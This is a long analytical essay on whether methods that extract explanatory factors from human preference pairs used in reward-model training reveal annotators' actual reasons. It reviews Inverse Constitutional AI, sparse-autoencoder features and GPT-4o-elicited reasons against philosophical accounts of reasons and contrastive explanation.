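# Do contrastive explanations of preference pairs recover annotators' real reasons?

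## Preference pairs, extracted factors and annotators' reasons

Companies train language models partly on human comparisons. A person, the annotator, reads a prompt and two responses and marks the better one. The prompt, the two responses and the mark make up a preference pair, with one chosen response and one rejected response. Large datasets hold tens of thousands of such pairs, and most pairs don't record why the annotator chose as they did. Since 2024, several research groups have tried to work this out by comparing chosen with rejected responses and producing short descriptions of what distinguishes the chosen responses, such as "more concise" or "does not refuse". Such a description is an extracted factor. Whether it is also the annotator's reason depends on what counts as a reason, and on evidence that the pair alone does not contain.

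In an invented example, someone asks how long to boil an egg so that the yolk stays runny. Response A says in one line to boil it for six minutes and then put it straight into cold water. Response B spends four paragraphs on egg sizes, altitude and types of pan, and near the end recommends nine minutes, which would set most of the yolk. The annotator picks A, and a method that has processed thousands of pairs gives the explanation that the annotator chose A because it was more concise. A is more concise, but it also has the right cooking time, answers in its first words, and appeared on the left of the screen. The label would be the same whichever of these led the annotator to choose A. What would make "because it was more concise" true?

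*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method in which a language model proposes written rules and a test keeps those that best reproduce the annotators' labels. Findeis and colleagues ran it on part of PRISM, a dataset of 8,011 conversations that 1,396 people held with 21 language models. The PRISM team had noticed that participants born in one region ranked a model named Mistral-7b unusually high, but had offered no concrete explanation. Findeis and colleagues extracted rules from 30 pairs in which those participants chose Mistral-7b, and wrote that the rules suggest the group prefers the model "due to" its conciseness. This is a much stronger claim than the one in their limitations section, where they write that the rules correlate with the labels and that they cannot confirm whether the annotators used them.

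### How developers collect and use the pairs

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes in unusual detail how one such dataset was made. The team, at NVIDIA, took prompts from two public collections of chatbot conversations and had two models from a pool of 17 answer each one. Three to five annotators then judged each pair independently. They used a six-option scale, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", with no option for a tie and a separate option for pairs in which neither response was valid. Each annotator also wrote a sentence or two justifying their choice, which annotators for most datasets are not asked to do. More than 6,400 annotators took part, and the finished dataset has 40,476 samples.

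After annotation, the team kept the three closest judgments for each sample, discarded the sample if those three lay more than two points apart, and otherwise averaged them into a single score. The label on a finished pair combines three people's judgments, so there may be no single "annotator's reason" behind it. The three roughly agree about how good one response is relative to the other, but one may have liked the brevity of the egg answer and another its accuracy, and the averaged score records neither reason. Some reasons may also come from the instructions, which asked people judging code to check whether it had enough comments, and people judging other languages to penalise answers in the wrong language. An annotator who marks down uncommented code may be following the guidelines without having any view on comments.

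Developers use the pairs mainly to train a reward model, which scores responses as annotators would. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the standard recipe. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions, then collect preference pairs and fit the reward model to them. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its responses get higher scores. ChatGPT made this recipe famous, and it is now one of several stages in finishing a model. Lambert credits it largely with improving style and capturing subtle preferences that are hard to quantify.

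Fitting a reward model takes some rule that links scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) traces to a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry:

P(A chosen) = σ(u(A) − u(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here u(A) and u(B) are the scores of the two responses, and the function σ turns the difference between them into a probability between 0 and 1. If the egg answers score u(A) = 2 and u(B) = 1, the difference is 1 and the probability that an annotator picks A is about 0.73. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same probability, since only the difference matters. The reward model learns the scores from annotators' labels. Each pair adds a penalty of −log σ(u(chosen) − u(rejected)), and training adjusts the scores to reduce the total. With the scores above, the penalty is 0.31 if the annotator chose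 A and 1.31 if the annotator chose B.

The formula has no term for an annotator's reason. An annotator who picked A for its brevity and another who picked it for the correct cooking time add the same 0.31. Over many pairs, the reward model may come to track brevity, accuracy or something else that tends to accompany both, and it can predict choices well in any of these cases. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that reward models can predict which response a judge will prefer but give no insight into why. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* lists, among the presumptions behind the practice, that pairwise preferences can serve as a basis of human values. The formula can predict choices without that presumption, but reading the scores as a record of what people care about requires it.

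Movva and colleagues also write down where a dataset comes from, as a product of three probabilities:

Pr(prompt) × Pr(two responses | prompt) × Pr(label | two responses, prompt)

The last term records the annotator's judgment. Language models usually supply the responses, and *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that an annotator cannot vote for a viewpoint that neither response expresses. A label is a judgment about two particular texts, so any reason behind it is first a reason for choosing one over the other.

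### What "the reason" can mean

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* separates three things that people confuse in everyday talk: what favours an action, what the agent thinks favours it, and what explains it. A tax on sugary drinks may be worth introducing because it will reduce child obesity, but ministers may introduce it because some of them own shares in a company that sells low-sugar drinks. An explanation can also include more than what the agent thinks favours the action. Othello thinks Desdemona's infidelity, which never happened, counts in favour of killing her. His jealousy helps explain why he kills her, but he doesn't think it counts in favour of doing so.

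In the egg example, the explanatory question is what caused the choice. Possible causes include some that the annotator would disown, such as the response's position on the screen. The encyclopedia describes experiments in which people choosing among identical items tended to take the one on the right, then justified the choice by claiming that the item was better. This may or may not be common in preference data. In the data of Wang and colleagues, the average score was −0.003 on a scale from −3 to 3, so annotators as a group did not lean to one side, though individual leanings could have cancelled out. Extracted factors would not reveal such leanings either. Movva and colleagues, for instance, shuffle the two responses at random before the analysis, and their features describe only the text. That is sensible for their purpose, but it means their method could not identify position as a cause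 of a choice.

A motivating reason is narrower. It is the consideration on which the annotator actually based the choice, and "A is short" or "A has the right time" could be one. Such a consideration can be mistaken and still be the annotator's reason, as with Othello. An annotator may also have no such reason. In *Position*, a paper on whether human feedback reflects genuine preferences, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found a PRISM participant who rated the same exchange, a "Hello" answered by "Hi there! How can I help you today?", at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. They examined 44 cases in which one person had given identical content scores at least 15 points apart, and classed 25 of them as having no real preference behind them. They had selected these cases for their inconsistency, so the proportion is a poor guide to annotation in general, and they accept that people probably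 do hold stable preferences where one response is clearly better. Still, an annotator without a tie button has to pick a response, so for some pairs there may have been no motivating reason, and an extraction method will find a difference between the two texts anyway.

A normative reason, in philosophers' terms, is a fact that really favours the response. Six minutes gives a runny yolk and nine does not, which counts in favour of A whether or not the annotator knew it. Someone who has never boiled an egg might choose A only because it is short, and be right by luck.

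A choice can have both a cause and a different motivating reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the suggestion that a bias to the right explains why the item on the right looks better to a person, who then chooses it because they think it is better. Discovering the bias does not show that the person gave a false account of what they saw in the item. Text features such as brevity can cause choices in the same way. A short answer is easier to read, so it may seem clear, and clarity may then be the annotator's reason for choosing it.

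### Having a reason and acting on it

This annotator could like short answers, notice that A was short, and still have chosen A for another reason. Donald Davidson argued in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963) that someone can have a reason to do a thing, and do it, "and yet this reason not be the reason why he did it." For Davidson, a reason consists of a favourable attitude, such as wanting a quick answer, and a belief that the action has the property that the attitude favours. The annotator may have two such reasons, one about length and one about the cooking time, and may have acted on the second alone.

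An annotator could choose A because it was short or because it was accurate, with the same wants and beliefs in both cases. Each reason would justify the choice in both cases, so justification cannot distinguish them. The difference lies in the "because" in "chose A because it was short", which Davidson took to be causal, meaning that the reason someone acts on is the one that brings the action about.

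*Reasons, actions, and the will* credits Davidson with overturning the consensus of his time that reasons could not be causes. *Actions, Reasons, and Motivational Strength* says that Davidson's argument gets its force from cases where someone acts on one reason rather than another. It objects that a causal theory can explain those cases only by adding that some reasons are stronger motives than others, and that opponents of the theory can add this too. Capraru, in *Why are people often rational?*, holds that these opponents have already met Davidson's challenge, but defends the causal view on a different ground: people very often do what they have reason to do, which would be a staggering coincidence if their reasons did not cause their actions.

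Both sides of this dispute try to explain the difference between having a reason and acting on it. A preference pair does not record that difference, which is a problem for extracted factors whichever side is right. An annotator who chose an answer for its brevity and one who chose it for its accuracy would leave the same pair of texts with the same label. Even if annotators value concise answers and the chosen answer was concise, it does not follow that they chose it for being concise. As Davidson pointed out, a person can have a reason for an action and perform it without acting for that reason.

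### Three strengths of the claim

The claim that annotators chose responses "because they were more concise" can be read in three ways. On the weakest reading, conciseness predicts choices, so guessing that an annotator will prefer the shorter of two new responses would be right more often than chance. On a stronger, causal reading, the annotator would have chosen differently, or at least been less likely to choose response A, if it had been longer but otherwise the same. On the strongest reading, conciseness was the annotators' motivating reason, meaning that they saw the response was concise and chose it for that reason.

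A result from Findeis and colleagues suggests that a rule can predict annotators' labels without plausibly describing their reasons. One of their candidate rules tells a judge to select the response that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity". Where the rule applied, it matched 57.1% of the labels in Chatbot Arena, a large dataset, and 57.7% in PRISM, modestly better than the 50% expected by chance. But it is very hard to believe that annotators chose responses for being overly lengthy, since "overly" means longer than one wants. Longer answers may have contained more of what they were looking for. Findeis and colleagues say that annotators probably did not consciously follow similar rules found in a third dataset.

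How much the gap matters depends on how the factor is used. Movva and colleagues say in a footnote that they cannot be sure their features causally affect human preference, and add that a model can learn a feature from the data either way. They are right, and prediction may be enough for a developer who wants to know what a model will learn from a dataset. A developer who plans to shorten all of a model's answers in the hope that people will like them better needs the causal claim. Anyone who tells a group of people what they want from AI, or writes it into a model's rules on their behalf, relies on the motivational claim. Findeis and colleagues warn that several explanations can fit the same group's labels equally well, and that a malicious user could choose the one that supports a prejudice. Their software shows a caution with every set of rules it generates.

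Inferences between the three readings can fail in either direction. A factor can predict choices because it correlates with the real cause, and a real cause can affect choices without the annotator ever considering it. A consideration that moved one annotator in twenty may also have too small an effect in the pooled data for any method to detect, so a factor's absence from the results does not show that no annotator had that reason. The following sections describe how the methods find factors, then test whether predictive factors cause choices and whether those causes are annotators' motives.

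## How explanations are extracted from preference pairs

A method that extracts factors from preference pairs must generate candidate descriptions and then decide which to keep. In Inverse Constitutional AI, a language model sees which response the annotator chose and writes candidates to explain the choice. Movva and colleagues find candidates from the texts alone and use the labels only at the end. Both methods keep a description if it helps predict the labels. They can therefore show directly only that conciseness, for example, predicts choices, which is the weakest reading of "because it was more concise".

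### Writing rules and testing them

Inverse Constitutional AI takes its name from constitutional AI, a training technique in which a language model judges responses by a written list of principles, the constitution. Findeis and colleagues start from the judgments and look for the list. They state the aim as an optimisation problem:

maximise agreement(p_o, p_M(c)) over constitutions c with at most n principles

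p_o stands for the annotators' labels, and p_M(c) for the labels that a language model M gives when it follows constitution c. Agreement is the percentage of pairs on which the two match. In most of the experiments, n is five. Findeis and colleagues call this compression because a few sentences represent a long list of labels. A constitution scores well if a model following it picks the same responses as the annotators, regardless of how the annotators made their choices.

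The algorithm has five steps. First, a language model is shown one pair at a time, with the chosen response marked as selected, and asked why the annotator selected it. It must reply with rules of ten words or fewer that begin "Select the response that". Each pair normally goes through two versions of this prompt, the second of which tells the model that the annotator was looking for bad samples and asks for rules that name a bad trait. Findeis and colleagues added the second version because a single prompt rarely produced both favourable and unfavourable rules. This version probably explains the odd rule that favoured responses for being "overly lengthy". The disapproving "overly" would then come from the prompt and not be evidence about the annotators.

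This step produces many near-duplicates. In the second step, the algorithm converts each rule into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and groups neighbouring rules. In the third, it keeps one random rule from each group. In the fourth, a model goes through every pair and decides which response each remaining rule favours, or that the rule doesn't apply. The algorithm then counts how often these votes match the annotators' labels. In the fifth, it discards rules with more incorrect votes than correct ones, along with rules that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs (the default setting). It ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect votes and keeps the top n.

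This ranking favours rules that apply to almost all pairs. In the PRISM conversations, the "overly lengthy" rule applied to 96.9% of pairs and matched 57.7% of those labels. A rule favouring numbered lists applied to only 17.7% of pairs but matched 71.6%. Per 100 PRISM pairs, the length rule gets about 15 more labels right than wrong and the list rule about 8, so the less accurate rule ranks higher. A consideration that came up in only 5% of pairs would fall below the 10% cut, even if it settled the choice in all of them.

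### What the rules reproduce

Findeis and colleagues test a constitution by comparing how often a model agrees with the labels when it follows the constitution and when it uses its own judgment. They started with synthetic data, for which they had written the true rules. Each synthetic dataset has 30 pairs, ten for each of three rules. One uses rules on which neither people nor models should have strong views, such as preferring stories about cats to stories about dogs. Another rewards truthful, helpful and polite answers, and a third reverses those labels. They then used AlpacaEval, a set of 648 pairs, each judged by four people, with both the original labels and every label reversed. The figures below are average agreement with the labels over six runs, using OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo for the synthetic data and GPT-4o for AlpacaEval.

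| Data | Without a constitution | With the extracted constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, arbitrary rules | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Synthetic, truthful, helpful and polite | 100% | 92.2% |
| Synthetic, same labels reversed | 0% | 84.4% |
| AlpacaEval, original labels | 72.6% | 68.5% |
| AlpacaEval, labels reversed | 26.9% | 66.4% |

The synthetic results come from the same pairs that produced the rules, so they show that the algorithm can describe a dataset, and leave open whether the rules would carry over to new pairs. They are still the most useful results here for the question of reasons, because someone knows the right answer. Findeis and colleagues say that the constitutions often correspond closely to the true rules. Many do. The best constitution for the arbitrary rules asks for cats, lemon ice cream and the colour blue. (The paper gives the colour rule as green over blue, but this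 constitution reproduced 29 of the 30 labels, which would be impossible if ten of them had favoured green.)

The worst of the six constitutions for the same data still matched 73.3% of the labels. Its rules favor a cat, but also the response that "focuses on stability and confidence in clothing choice" and one that "suggests a tangy treat for refreshment". The labels did not depend on stability or refreshment. A language model had written a short argument for each T-shirt and each ice cream, and the arguments for blue T-shirts and lemon ice cream presumably tended to mention these qualities. So even with simple true rules and no disagreement among annotators, the algorithm sometimes returned a feature that was only correlated with the real one.

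On AlpacaEval, Findeis and colleagues extracted rules from 65 pairs and tested them on 65 others. GPT-4o matched the original labels slightly more often without the rules than with them. The researchers had expected no improvement, since developers had already trained the model on similar preferences. But the model would have agreed with most of the labels anyway, so the test is weak evidence of whether the rules are good.

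The rules clearly carry information when the labels are reversed. A larger test with 324 pairs for extraction and 324 for testing gave a smaller gain, from 33.8% to 61.5%. It's less clear that the individual rules cause the gain. Findeis and colleagues suggest that a few principles contrary to a model's training may bring out an "opposite persona" that chooses against the model's usual judgment, even on pairs the principles don't cover. It is also strange to treat these rules as explanations of choices. One rule, to select the response that "contains incorrect or nonsensical logic", helps reproduce labels that the researchers made by swapping the answers, so no annotator could have had that reason, or any other, for making them.

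The rules also change from run to run. For the original AlpacaEval labels, the best constitution starts by favouring responses with redundant information, while the worst starts with a neutral and informative tone and then correct spelling. Findeis and colleagues later tested an almost identical redundancy rule on all 648 pairs, using a cheaper model to cast the votes. The rule applied to 7.3% of the pairs and matched 44.7% of their labels, which is worse than guessing, though the figure is rough because it covers fewer than 50 pairs. Still, someone who ran the algorithm once and got the best constitution would have drawn a conclusion about annotators from its first rule that didn't hold in the full dataset.

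### Finding features before looking at the choices

Movva and colleagues distinguish measurable preferences from expressed preferences, which a single list of rules doesn't separate. A measurable preference is a feature that differs between the two responses in a dataset's pairs. If both responses in every pair express secular values, or both express traditional ones, the labels can't show which values annotators prefer. An expressed preference is a measurable feature that also predicts which response the annotator chose. Measurable preferences depend only on the texts, so a developer can study them before paying anyone to label the pairs.

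To find measurable preferences, Movva and colleagues convert each response into an embedding of 1,536 numbers and subtract one embedding from the other. The result encodes how the responses differ, but not in a form people can read. They then train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that learns to rebuild each difference from a short list of features, using only a few at a time. Their list has 32 features for each dataset, and about four are active in a typical pair. A positive value means response A has more of the feature, and a negative value means B does. For the two egg answers, one feature might be strongly positive because A answers directly, and another negative because B covers many circumstances.

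The features are numerical, so a language model puts each one into words. It reads five pairs in which the feature is especially strong and describes what most clearly distinguishes the responses. A second model then reads 300 other pairs and judges which response fits the description better. Movva and colleagues keep the feature if these judgments correlate significantly with its values. About 20 of the 32 features pass in an average dataset. The mean correlation is 0.33, so many descriptions fit their features only loosely. Movva and colleagues advise users to treat the descriptions as a starting point and read the pairs themselves.

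The annotators' choices enter in the last step, a logistic regression for each feature:

Pr(y = 1) = σ(α + β_j z_j + γx)

Here y is 1 if the annotator chose response A, and σ is the function that turns scores into probabilities in the Bradley-Terry model. z_j is the value of feature j, and x is the difference in word count between the responses. α sets the baseline, γ measures the effect of length, and β_j measures how strongly the feature predicts the choice among pairs with the same difference in length. Movva and colleagues rescale z_j and x so that one unit is one standard deviation. If β_j is 0.4, a feature value one standard deviation higher multiplies the odds of choosing A by about 1.5, which turns a 50% chance into 60%.

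Movva and colleagues control for length because earlier research had shown that it matters, and they wanted to find out what else does. This is sensible, but it affects which explanations the method can produce. If annotators like short answers, the length coefficient γ absorbs most of that effect, and "more concise" may not appear as an explanation. When they leave the control out, features resembling length show up among the expressed preferences. Whether annotators seem to care about conciseness can therefore depend on whether the analysis controls for length, even though their choices are the same.

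Accuracy is harder to recover, whatever the settings. Movva and colleagues remove questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, partly because text embeddings are unlikely to encode whether an answer is correct. If an annotator chose the six-minute egg because six minutes is right, this method is poorly suited to finding that reason. If accurate answers in a dataset also tended to be direct, the method could attribute annotators' choices to directness instead.

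### How much the features predict

Movva and colleagues measure how well a model predicts annotators' choices with the AUC, or area under the curve. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random pair in which the annotator chose A than to a random pair in which the annotator chose B. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. To estimate the best achievable result, they trained a reward model with three billion parameters on the same data. The last column shows the features' improvement over guessing as a share of the reward model's improvement.

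| Dataset | Named features | Reward model | Share of improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 0.700 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.789 | 30% |
| Average | 0.672 | 0.766 | 67% |

The Chatbot Arena result is impressive because a handful of readable features predicts people's choices almost as well as a model that nobody can interpret. In HH-RLHF, a dataset of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, the features miss most of what the reward model can predict. Movva and colleagues suggest that part of the gap may come from whether a response is correct for its particular prompt, which features of the responses alone would capture badly. In a related test, they added terms for how prompt and response interact to the full embeddings, and the AUC on HH-RLHF rose from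 0.647 to 0.674, still far below the reward model's 0.789.

The 93% share compares one predictor with another, and both could rely on features that correlate with what annotators cared about. It does not mean that the features account for 93% of annotators' reasons.

Movva and colleagues also compared their method with Inverse Constitutional AI on five datasets. For each dataset, they put each method's ten strongest factors into a regression with length, to test whether each factor added predictive power beyond the other nine. Of 50 factors per method, 43 of theirs were statistically significant, against 28 from Inverse Constitutional AI. When they put both methods' factors into the same regression, 34 of theirs and 21 of the others remained significant. They take this as a sign that the methods can complement each other, with theirs finding more specific patterns and Inverse Constitutional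 AI finding broader principles. For anyone trying to infer annotators' reasons, it also means that a factor can pass a reasonable statistical test while the list omits many other predictive factors.

### Asking for likely reasons and scoring fixed factors

A simpler approach is to ask a language model why people chose as they did and count the answers. Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025), in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, gave GPT-4o 18,319 Chatbot Arena conversations, each with the user's choice, and asked it for the most likely stylistic reasons behind that choice. GPT-4o produced 4,469 different preferences. The researchers merged similar ones and dropped categories found in under 1% of the conversations, which left 21. Clarity was the most common, appearing in 48% of conversations, followed by thoroughness and accuracy.

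Vodrahalli and colleagues say in their abstract that these 21 categories capture over 89% of "preference variation across individuals", but the figure is the share of GPT-4o's 4,469 phrases that fall into the categories. It shows that GPT-4o's explanations are repetitive, which could be because people have few reasons or because the model reuses the same words.

To check the explanations, Vodrahalli and colleagues showed 50 online raters 20 pairs each, told them which response other people had preferred, and asked them to pick likely reasons from six options. One option was a reason GPT-4o had given for that pair, four came from wider pools of its reasons, and the last was "other reason(s)". Raters picked the reason written for the pair about 70% of the time and "other" about 8% of the time. The researchers conclude from this that their categories cover more than 90% of "all real human preferences".

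The experiment can't support so strong a claim, because the raters, like GPT-4o, were guessing at strangers' reasons. A phrase written about these two responses should also seem more apt than phrases written about other pairs, whether or not it matches the original user's thinking. The raters' answers are good evidence that people who read the texts find GPT-4o's explanations plausible.

An experiment by Findeis and colleagues suggests that plausibility is a weak filter for proposed rules, and that most of the value comes from checking the rules against other choices. The researchers removed the testing and filtering steps from their algorithm and picked at random from the rules that the language model had proposed, each written as a likely reason for some annotator's choice. Agreement fell from 86.7% to 51.7% on the synthetic data with arbitrary rules, and from 66.4% to 40.8% on the reversed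 AlpacaEval labels.

Other researchers decide on the factors in advance. Oh, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Factor Level Preferences to Improve Human-Model Alignment*, compiled 13 from earlier work on evaluating text, including length, coherence and whether a summary keeps the intent of the original. They score each factor by counting pairs:

score = (C − D) / (C + D + T)

The score is (C − D)/(C + D + T), where C is the number of pairs in which the preferred response has more of the factor, D is the number in which the other response has more, and T is the number of ties. With 60 pairs on one side, 40 on the other and no ties, the score is 0.2. Inverse Constitutional AI ranks rules by a similar subtraction but doesn't divide by the number of pairs, which is why rules that apply to many pairs rank so high.

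For summaries of Reddit posts, the highest human scores were 0.596 for keeping the original's intent and 0.594 for matching its formality. For answers to questions on an academic Reddit forum, no factor scored above 0.248. Oh and colleagues call these scores the influence of each factor, but the formula scores each factor separately, so it can't distinguish a factor's influence from its correlation with other factors. The two nearly equal scores for summaries might mean that annotators valued both qualities, or that summaries faithful in one way are usually faithful in the other and annotators noticed only one. A fixed list of factors makes results easy to compare across tasks and between people and models, which was the study's main purpose, but it can't reveal reasons that aren't on the list.

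### What the authors claim for their results

All of these papers use the language of explanation, but their authors differ in how fully they endorse it. Findeis and colleagues are the most careful. They concede that annotators may not have used the rules, and they write that the method provides information about particular datasets, not about annotators' reasoning more broadly. Better agreement with the labels wouldn't solve the problem, because several constitutions can fit equally well, an instance of what the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect. The labels then can't show which of those constitutions, if any, an annotator followed.

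They add that a constitution of a few principles simplifies the process that produced the labels, and that some labels may not fit any short list. For example, an annotator who weighed accuracy against tone differently for a medical question than for a joke would be hard to describe in five ten-word rules.

Movva and colleagues also decline to call their features causes. Both disclaimers are warranted, because neither procedure involves changing a response to see whether the choice changes, or asking annotators what they had in mind. Vodrahalli and colleagues and Oh and colleagues write more freely of underlying preferences and driving factors, but their evidence is no stronger in this respect.

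### The case for auditing

These methods can often be useful to a developer even if they describe nobody's reasoning. Findeis and colleagues point out that a harmful rule that fits a dataset is a problem even if no annotator followed it. A reward model trained on the same labels may learn that rule, which would then be much harder to notice among millions of parameters. A developer who finds the rule in the data first can remove some of the pairs or collect others to balance them.

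Movva and colleagues tested this use directly on Chatbot Arena, where the feature with the largest effect was refusal. Annotators strongly tended to reject responses that declined a request. The researchers reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where this feature was strongest and trained a reward model on the modified data. Its accuracy on the safety questions of RewardBench 2, a standard test for reward models, was 46.2%, compared with 8.9% for a model trained on the original labels and 25% for guessing. Accuracy on the other parts of the test, which include mathematics and instruction following, didn't change measurably.

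This evidence is causal because the researchers changed the labels and got a different reward model. But it only shows how the labels affect training, and the result holds whatever the original annotators were thinking. Some may have wanted the harmful content, and others may have been curious to see what a model would say.

Auditing still takes judgment, because the description "refuses user's request" applies whether or not the refusal was warranted. Movva and colleagues looked at the pairs behind the refusal feature and found that the refused requests were toxic. If the models had been refusing harmless requests, annotators would have been right to reject the refusals, and reversing their labels would have taught the reward model to favour needless caution.

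An audit that finds no bias is also weak evidence that a dataset is harmless. Findeis and colleagues found no direct sign of bias related to gender or minorities in the datasets they studied, but they warn against treating this as reassurance. Such biases may affect only a small part of the data, and their algorithm looks mainly for rules that apply widely.

The defence works for claims about labels and the models trained on them, but not for claims about people's reasons, such as the suggestion that some PRISM participants preferred Mistral-7b for its conciseness.

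## What philosophers require of an answer to "why this rather than that?"

The claim that annotators chose responses for their conciseness answers the contrastive question of why they chose those responses rather than the other response in each pair. Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about what a correct answer to such a question must contain. Their accounts, developed with examples about diseases, bank robberies and a trip to Melbourne, also lead to different conclusions about preference pairs.

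In *Contrastive Causal Explanation and the Explanatoriness of Deterministic and Probabilistic Hypotheses Theories*, Sober names Fred Dretske, Bas van Fraassen and Alan Garfinkel as philosophers who argued that all explanations are contrastive. Hitchcock (1996), in *The Role of Contrast in Causal and Explanatory Claims*, traces a literature on emphasis in causal claims back to Dretske, and a largely separate one on why-questions to van Fraassen. An example in *Contrastive Explanation* (2012), in which Susan has robbed a sports shop, shows that emphasis can change whether a causal claim is true. It may be true that the police arrested her because she *stole* the bicycle, rather than buying it, but false that they arrested her because she stole the *bicycle*, rather than the skis.

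Van Fraassen's best-known example is the question "Why did Adam eat the apple?" Gijsbers (2011) points out in *Explanation and determination* that this could mean why he ate it rather than throwing it away, or rather than eating another fruit. "He was hungry" may answer the first question but not the second. Garfinkel's example is the bank robber Willie Sutton, who told a priest that he robbed banks because that was where the money was. This explains why Sutton robbed banks rather than sweet shops, but the priest wanted to know why he robbed anything.

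The foil is the alternative that did not happen. In the egg example, the annotator chose the short, accurate response A, so the foil is choosing B. Elzein (2019) defines a contrastive explanation of a choice as a causal explanation of why someone did one thing rather than another.

### Ruling out the foil, and Lewis's invitation

The simplest account, which Lipton calls the exclusion model in *Making a Difference*, explains why the fact occurred and then points out that it ruled out the foil. Preference pairs seem to fit this model, because an annotator who marks A as better can't also mark B as better. But the model can't account for why an explanation that works for one foil can fail for another. Suppose Johnson wins a race at high altitude, where Johnson runs well and Christie doesn't. The altitude may explain why Johnson won rather than Christie, but not why Johnson won rather than Williams,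 who also specialises in high altitude. On the exclusion model it should explain both, since Johnson's win ruled out a win by either rival.

The same would be true if response B had also recommended six minutes. The annotator might still have chosen A partly because six minutes is right, and would have rejected A if it had given the wrong time. But the cooking time wouldn't explain why they chose A over B, since both responses got it right.

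David Lewis argues in *Causal Explanation* that every event has an enormous causal history, and that to explain the event is to give some information about that history. The answer to a contrastive question should leave out anything that would also have been part of the foil's history, had the foil occurred. Lewis visited Melbourne in 1979, rather than Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington, because Monash University invited him. He also liked places with good friends, good philosophy and plenty of trains, but that doesn't explain the contrast, because he would have gone to any of the other places partly for those reasons. Similarly, an annotator's wish to finish the batch before lunch helped bring about the choice of A, but it doesn't explain why the annotator chose A rather than B, since it would also have contributed to choosing B.

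Lipton objects that Oxford might have invited Lewis too. The Monash invitation would still have been a cause of his going to Monash and would not have been a cause of his going to Oxford, so it would pass Lewis's test. But it wouldn't explain why he went to Monash rather than Oxford. In the version of the egg example with two accurate answers, A's accuracy passes the test in the same way, because it would not have caused anyone to choose B.

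Lipton argues that appealing to kinds of cause would not repair the account, because it would exclude too many explanations. Suppose Lewis goes only where he is invited, and only Monash invited him. The invitation is then a good explanation of why he went to Monash rather than Oxford, but the repair rules it out, because an invitation would also have been a cause of his going to Oxford.

### A cause with no counterpart

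Lipton's account starts from cases where fact and foil could both have happened. For example, Smith and Jones could both have contracted paresis, a disease that only people with untreated syphilis get. If only Smith had syphilis, that explains why Smith rather than Jones contracted paresis. If both had it, Smith's syphilis is still a cause of his paresis but no longer explains the contrast. Lewis's test wrongly counts it as explaining the contrast even then, since Smith's syphilis would never have been a cause of paresis in Jones.

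The explanation must cite a cause of the fact that has no corresponding event in the foil's history. The Monash invitation qualifies if Oxford sent none. Lipton modelled this requirement on John Stuart Mill's method of difference, a rule for finding causes. If two cases share every possible cause except one, and the effect occurs only in the case where that one is present, one can infer that it is a cause. Lipton instead uses such a difference to explain the contrast.

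Contrast with an actual foil can also make some explanations more precise. In *Contrastive Explanation and the Many Absences Problem*, Lavelle, Botterill and Lock (2012) ask why people say that milk went off because Clover didn't put it back in the fridge, when the Queen didn't put it back either. They argue that an absence is explanatory when it meets the standards of a contrastive question asked in a particular context. Extracted factors include absences, such as "does not refuse", and every response lacks many other things too. The absence of a refusal in A can explain why an annotator preferred it to a response that refuses, but not why they preferred it to another response that doesn't refuse.

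Sober objects that Lipton's account doesn't fit choices well. Smith and Jones have separate medical histories, one for each outcome. Sutton's choice to rob a bank rather than a sweet shop has a single history. He believed the bank had more money and he wanted as much as possible, and this combination caused him both to rob the bank and not to rob the shop. An annotator who wants a quick answer and believes that A is quicker than B is in the same position, with no second annotator or second decision from which the cause is missing.

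Gijsbers makes a related point about prizes. If Kate rather than Frank won an essay prize, the fact that Kate wrote a good essay doesn't explain why, because Frank may have written one too. The explanation has to be that Kate's was better. Explanations of forced choices have to be comparative in this way, and "A was concise" is short for a claim about both responses.

### What Lipton leaves open

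Lipton lists several questions that the account doesn't settle, and most of them come up for preference pairs. One is how to describe the cause. A is short, takes five seconds to read and contains no digressions, while B has none of these properties, and a developer would respond differently to each description. Another is what counts as the corresponding event in the foil's history. Cambridge didn't invite Lewis either, but that is irrelevant to why he chose Monash over Oxford. Lipton also asks whether the corresponding event need only be absent, or whether it must also be something that would have helped bring about the foil. Perhaps B's wrong cooking time put the annotator off, but correcting it would not have helped B, because the annotator would never have read all four paragraphs.

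Some contrasts don't involve two actual cases. For example, the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell because the temperature rose, and this explanation doesn't require a second thermometer. Lipton admits that it is hard to see what a missing counterpart would be here.

The most serious gap concerns multiple differences. Lipton says that real cases seldom, if ever, have only one causal difference between fact and foil, and that an account needs to cover differences that work together and differences that work against each other. The egg answers have both kinds, as two paragraphs of ordinary text normally do. A's brevity and its correct time may each have favoured A, while B's advice about altitude may have favoured B. Lipton asks what an explanation should cite in such a case but does not answer the question.

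### Probability and the forced choice

Hitchcock's account can at least handle factors one by one. *Contrastive Explanation and the Demons of Determinism* (Hitchcock, 1999) argues that if chance events can be explained at all, we can also explain why one occurred rather than another, even when nothing determined the outcome. This matters here because annotators may choose differently when they see the same pair again.

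Sober quotes the condition. With K for background knowledge, a factor X is relevant to why the fact occurred rather than the foil when

Pr(fact | X, K, fact or foil) ≠ Pr(fact | K, fact or foil)

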